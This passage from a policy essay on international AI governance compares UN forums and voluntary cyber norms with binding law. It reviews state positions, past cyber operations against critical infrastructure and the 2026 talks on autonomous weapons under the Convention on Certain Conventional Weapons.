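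But governments left military uses out of most of those principles. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. The General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which asks states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law, covers only the non-military domain. States made these exceptions deliberately, and a merged forum would have to reopen them. Separate tracks at least keep disputes over military secrets out of the civilian talks. An easier fix would be to keep both tracks and give one an explicit mandate for the security risks of civilian models.

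### The American, Russian and Chinese positions

The United States objects to the UN's involvement more than to any particular norm. In 2025 its delegation said the military AI resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Just Security summarises the US argument as a claim that settling the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of sovereignty. The United States then stayed away from Geneva in June 2026. It has not rejected the REAIM summits in the same way.

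The objection is legally weak because a voluntary norm does not take away any state's rights. It is stronger politically, because governments cite norms against states that ignore them, and some want to turn the norms into law later. But the United States accepted that risk in 2015, when it promoted several of the cyber norms, and it voted for the first military AI resolution in 2024.

Russia told the Geneva meeting that it did not object to a dialogue on military AI so long as it worked by consensus, included everyone and engaged all the major powers. It called the REAIM process "destructive", an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions. Russia prefers the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states discuss disarmament and make recommendations by consensus. It praised the Commission's universal membership and specialised work, and thought it could agree on practical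 guiding principles. Just Security suspects that Russia's preference for the Commission is partly mischievous. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the Commission could meet only informally.

Russia has been less attached to consensus on civilian AI. It put its November draft to a vote and won with the support of 79 of the UN's 193 members. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, described the supporters as countries that want a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations".

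China favours a UN process more than the other two do. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* quotes China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". He was also open to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. China later voted for resolution 80/58, backed a new process in Geneva and accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. In October 2026 it published its Xiong'an Vision, which calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. But China has also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would add another forum. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its current military advantages.

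### Consensus or a majority vote

Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might draw in the major powers. This is plausible for Russia, which has set consensus as one of its conditions, but Russia might attend mainly to keep the results weak.

The evidence on the United States is mixed. In the Disarmament Commission, which already decides by consensus, the United States used its veto to keep the subject off the agenda. But the same administration let the final report of the second cyber OEWG pass by consensus in July 2025, along with the plan for a permanent forum. That report reaffirmed norms the United States had helped to write, whereas a new group on military AI would start with no comparable norms to reaffirm.

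The talks on LAWS show the drawback of requiring consensus. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that the expert group's mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", which is why American and Russian objections carried such weight in November. Under the same rule, the Global Mechanism has struggled even to settle who appoints its co-facilitators.

Majority voting avoids this. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on important questions and a simple majority on others, and the military AI resolutions have easily met both thresholds. But a voluntary norm works only if the states whose conduct it concerns feel some obligation to follow it. The resolution on nuclear command systems passed by a wide margin, but it is hard to see what the resolution has changed in the nuclear-armed states that voted against it.

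States could vote to create a group and still require consensus for the norms it writes. They did this in 2018, when the General Assembly set up the first cyber OEWG. The United States voted against creating the group but took part in it and joined the consensus on its report in 2021. The comparison with AI is imperfect because in 2018 the United States wanted UN cyber norms and objected to Russia's forum for them, whereas in 2026 it objects to the UN taking on AI governance in any forum.

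## Voluntary norms or binding law

Whichever forum takes up AI, states will have to decide whether its rules should be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty argue that voluntary norms let a government get credit for joining the consensus without changing its behaviour. If it later ignores a norm, no other state gains a legal claim against it.

Their second argument is harder to answer. Norms made on the same terms as the cyber norms could not ban a weapon that is lawful today. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A treaty can also outlast the government that signs it. Ratification often brings changes to national law and military manuals, and a later government has to withdraw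 openly to be free of the treaty. The United States suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI without openly withdrawing from it.

### The cyber norms in practice

Four operations since 2015 test the first argument. All of them bear on norm (f), on critical infrastructure.

| Operation | What happened | Norm | Who made the accusation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 and December 2016 | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and a year later to part of Kyiv | (f) | Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the first attack; the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 | EU sanctions on their unit in 2020; no trial |
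| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware hidden in an update to Ukrainian tax software wiped computers worldwide; the White House put the damage at over $10 billion | (f) and (i) | The United Kingdom, the United States and allies blamed Russia in February 2018 | US sanctions in 2018; EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine | (f) | The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and others blamed Russia that May | Joint condemnation |
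| Volt Typhoon, public since May 2023 | Hackers gained long-term access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks | (f), doubtfully | The United States and four allies blamed China | US authorities removed malware from hundreds of routers; China denied involvement |

The first attack on Ukraine's power supply took place on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the new norms. A Russian expert had helped to write them. Russia denied responsibility, and the sanctions did not stop the unit that Western governments blamed. The security company Mandiant found that the unit caused another blackout in Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. If the accusers are right, Russia agreed to the norms and continued its attacks, at least against Ukraine.

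NotPetya is the clearest breach of the four, because the malware spread indiscriminately and hit companies with no part in the conflict, such as the shipping firm Maersk. The Viasat attack is less clear-cut because Ukraine's army used the network, and armed forces may lawfully attack an enemy's military communications. But the attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines.

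Volt Typhoon may not breach norm (f). The norm covers activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its services, whereas US agencies described hackers preparing to do so in a future crisis. The United States may have made similar preparations. The New York Times reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

Famous attacks do not show how often states comply with the norms, because restraint is rarely reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of publicly known state operations since 2005 lists 34 countries as suspected sponsors and attributes 77 per cent of the operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But it relies on public reports, many from Western companies, so it probably undercounts Western operations. It also does not sort operations by norm. UNIDIR runs a voluntary survey in which governments describe their own policies for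 implementing the norms, but what foreign ministries report may differ from what intelligence services do. Neither source provides a rate of compliance. States discussed implementation again on 21 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, but the forum where they met has no procedure for ruling on whether a state has complied.

### How a norm can work without binding anyone

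In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for norms. Advocates first persuade a few states. Once a critical mass has joined, others follow, partly to protect their reputations. In the last stage, officials follow the norm out of habit. The cyber norms went through these stages out of order, since every state accepted them at the UN before many had done much to implement them at home. Acceptance required little of states, so it is weak evidence that following the norms will become habitual.

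Defenders of the norms reply that they are useful in the meantime. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack, it said Russia's behaviour was contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Without the 2015 report, the EU would have had to argue from the general terms of the UN Charter. Governments can also build policy on the norms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations endorsed all eleven in 2018. Since September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are exploiting. This rule fits norm (j), though the EU might well have passed it anyway.

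Norms can also become law. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on outer space, and four years later a treaty made most of the declaration's principles binding. But both superpowers wanted that treaty, and neither the United States nor Russia currently wants one on AI.

States also break treaties. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violated the UN Charter, so a binding version of norm (f) would probably not have protected the satellite modems. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The Syrian case also shows what a treaty can add, because the investigators had a mandate to establish the facts and the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

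Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) separates three features of a rule: how far it binds, how precise it is, and whether states have delegated its interpretation and enforcement to a third party. The Chemical Weapons Convention is strong on all three. An autonomous weapons treaty with no inspectors would bind its members but leave them to accuse one another of violations, much as states do now in cyberspace.

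Attacks continue whether a norm has some effect or none, so counting them cannot show whether it works. A better test would compare attacks on similar targets before and after 2015. If norm (k) works, attacks on emergency response teams should have fallen relative to attacks on other government networks. Few attacks on these teams are publicly known, but that may be because states have little to gain from them. Evidence that a state held back from an attack it stood to gain from, such as a declassified order that called off an operation because of a norm, would be much stronger. So would a government's criticism of an ally for breaking a norm, since governments have mostly used the norms against rivals.

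In 1986 the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. A state that only denies the facts confirms the rule less, because governments deny most covert operations whatever the rules are. If states began to claim responsibility openly for attacks on civilian power grids, without offering any justification, norm (f) would be close to useless.

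### The autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a test case for the treaty route. Its 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

The CCW parties took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that they then set up a formal expert group at their 2016 review conference. This group is called a GGE, like the cyber groups, but it is open to all CCW parties, so its membership is closer to that of an OEWG.

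In 2019 the group completed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. These principles are unrelated to the eleven cyber norms. The most important are that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. Others concern risk assessment, the danger of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and the need to avoid describing machines as if they were people. The principles do not define autonomous weapons or ban them.

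The text that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 goes further. It covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, but excludes those where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the text, states should keep the systems it covers under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of operations, and be able to switch the systems off where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and operators trusting the machine too much.

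The group took 30 days of formal meetings over three years to reach this result. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions of important paragraphs. The ICRC pointed out that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped. The remaining text mostly restates existing law and adds practical measures, roughly as the cyber norms do.

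Support for a treaty was still growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Support was broader in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second in 2024 set up consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained.

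### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans for the expert group:

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
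| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The conference's decision | An instrument of unspecified legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

The US argued that states could apply a non-binding document at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changes. But the US timetable scheduled the first version at least a year after either draft protocol. States might have missed the deadline for a protocol, and would still have had to ratify it, but the plans do not support the claim that voluntary rules necessarily come sooner.

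Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, followed the last night of talks. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the supporters of a treaty gave way in stages. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules.

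Accounts differ on what the conference formally adopted. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), written from a draft before the talks had ended, reported that states had adopted a final declaration. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, stressed that states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. The official final document resolves most of the disagreement. According to 日本時事新聞's description of the version on the UN's website, states adopted the document itself, with oral amendments, but not the agenda, the rules of procedure or the preamble to the final declaration, and they never carried out their formal review of the convention. The expert group's new mandate therefore rests on an adopted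 text.

That mandate is weaker than most states wanted, but it goes further than the group's earlier ones. In 2021 the group had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 its task became to formulate elements of an instrument. Now it has to write the instrument and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Both the recommendation and any protocol need consensus. The group next meets on 1–5 March 2027.

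Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could include the prohibitions that Russia rejected. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties, and members can leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine ban after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A new treaty could still put pressure on states that don't join, but it would not bind those with the most advanced weapons.

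### Where AI differs from cyber

Whether a rule on AI is binding or voluntary, other states need some way to tell when a government has broken it. In one respect this is harder for military AI than for cyberattacks. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's own computers, which the victim can examine, but military AI may leave no comparable evidence. A missile strike looks the same from the ground whether an officer spent an hour or a second checking the machine's recommendation. Even a weapon's wreckage may not show whether a rule was broken. In 2021 UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish whether any drone had chosen its own target.

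Identifying who launched a weapon is usually easier than identifying who was behind a hack, because armies at war often know who is firing at them and can recover the debris. It is harder to establish why a strike hit a hospital, for example. The cause might be a commander's decision, a faulty model or bad data, and the attacker holds the records that would show which it was. In the September text, states at least agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A rule on keeping records would make that principle easier to apply, but only if someone outside the attacking army could see them.

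AI-assisted hacking is hard to attribute, like other hacking, though a company that runs the model on its own servers can sometimes see who is using it and how. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The company could reconstruct much of the operation from its own records. It would have had no such records if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

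Companies also had a large part in exposing cyber operations. Microsoft published its findings on Volt Typhoon the same day as the US government. With frontier AI, governments depend on companies for prevention too. Neither a treaty nor a voluntary norm would normally bind developers directly, but a treaty could require its members to pass laws that do. Even then, a company may not be able to see how an army uses its model on a classified network.
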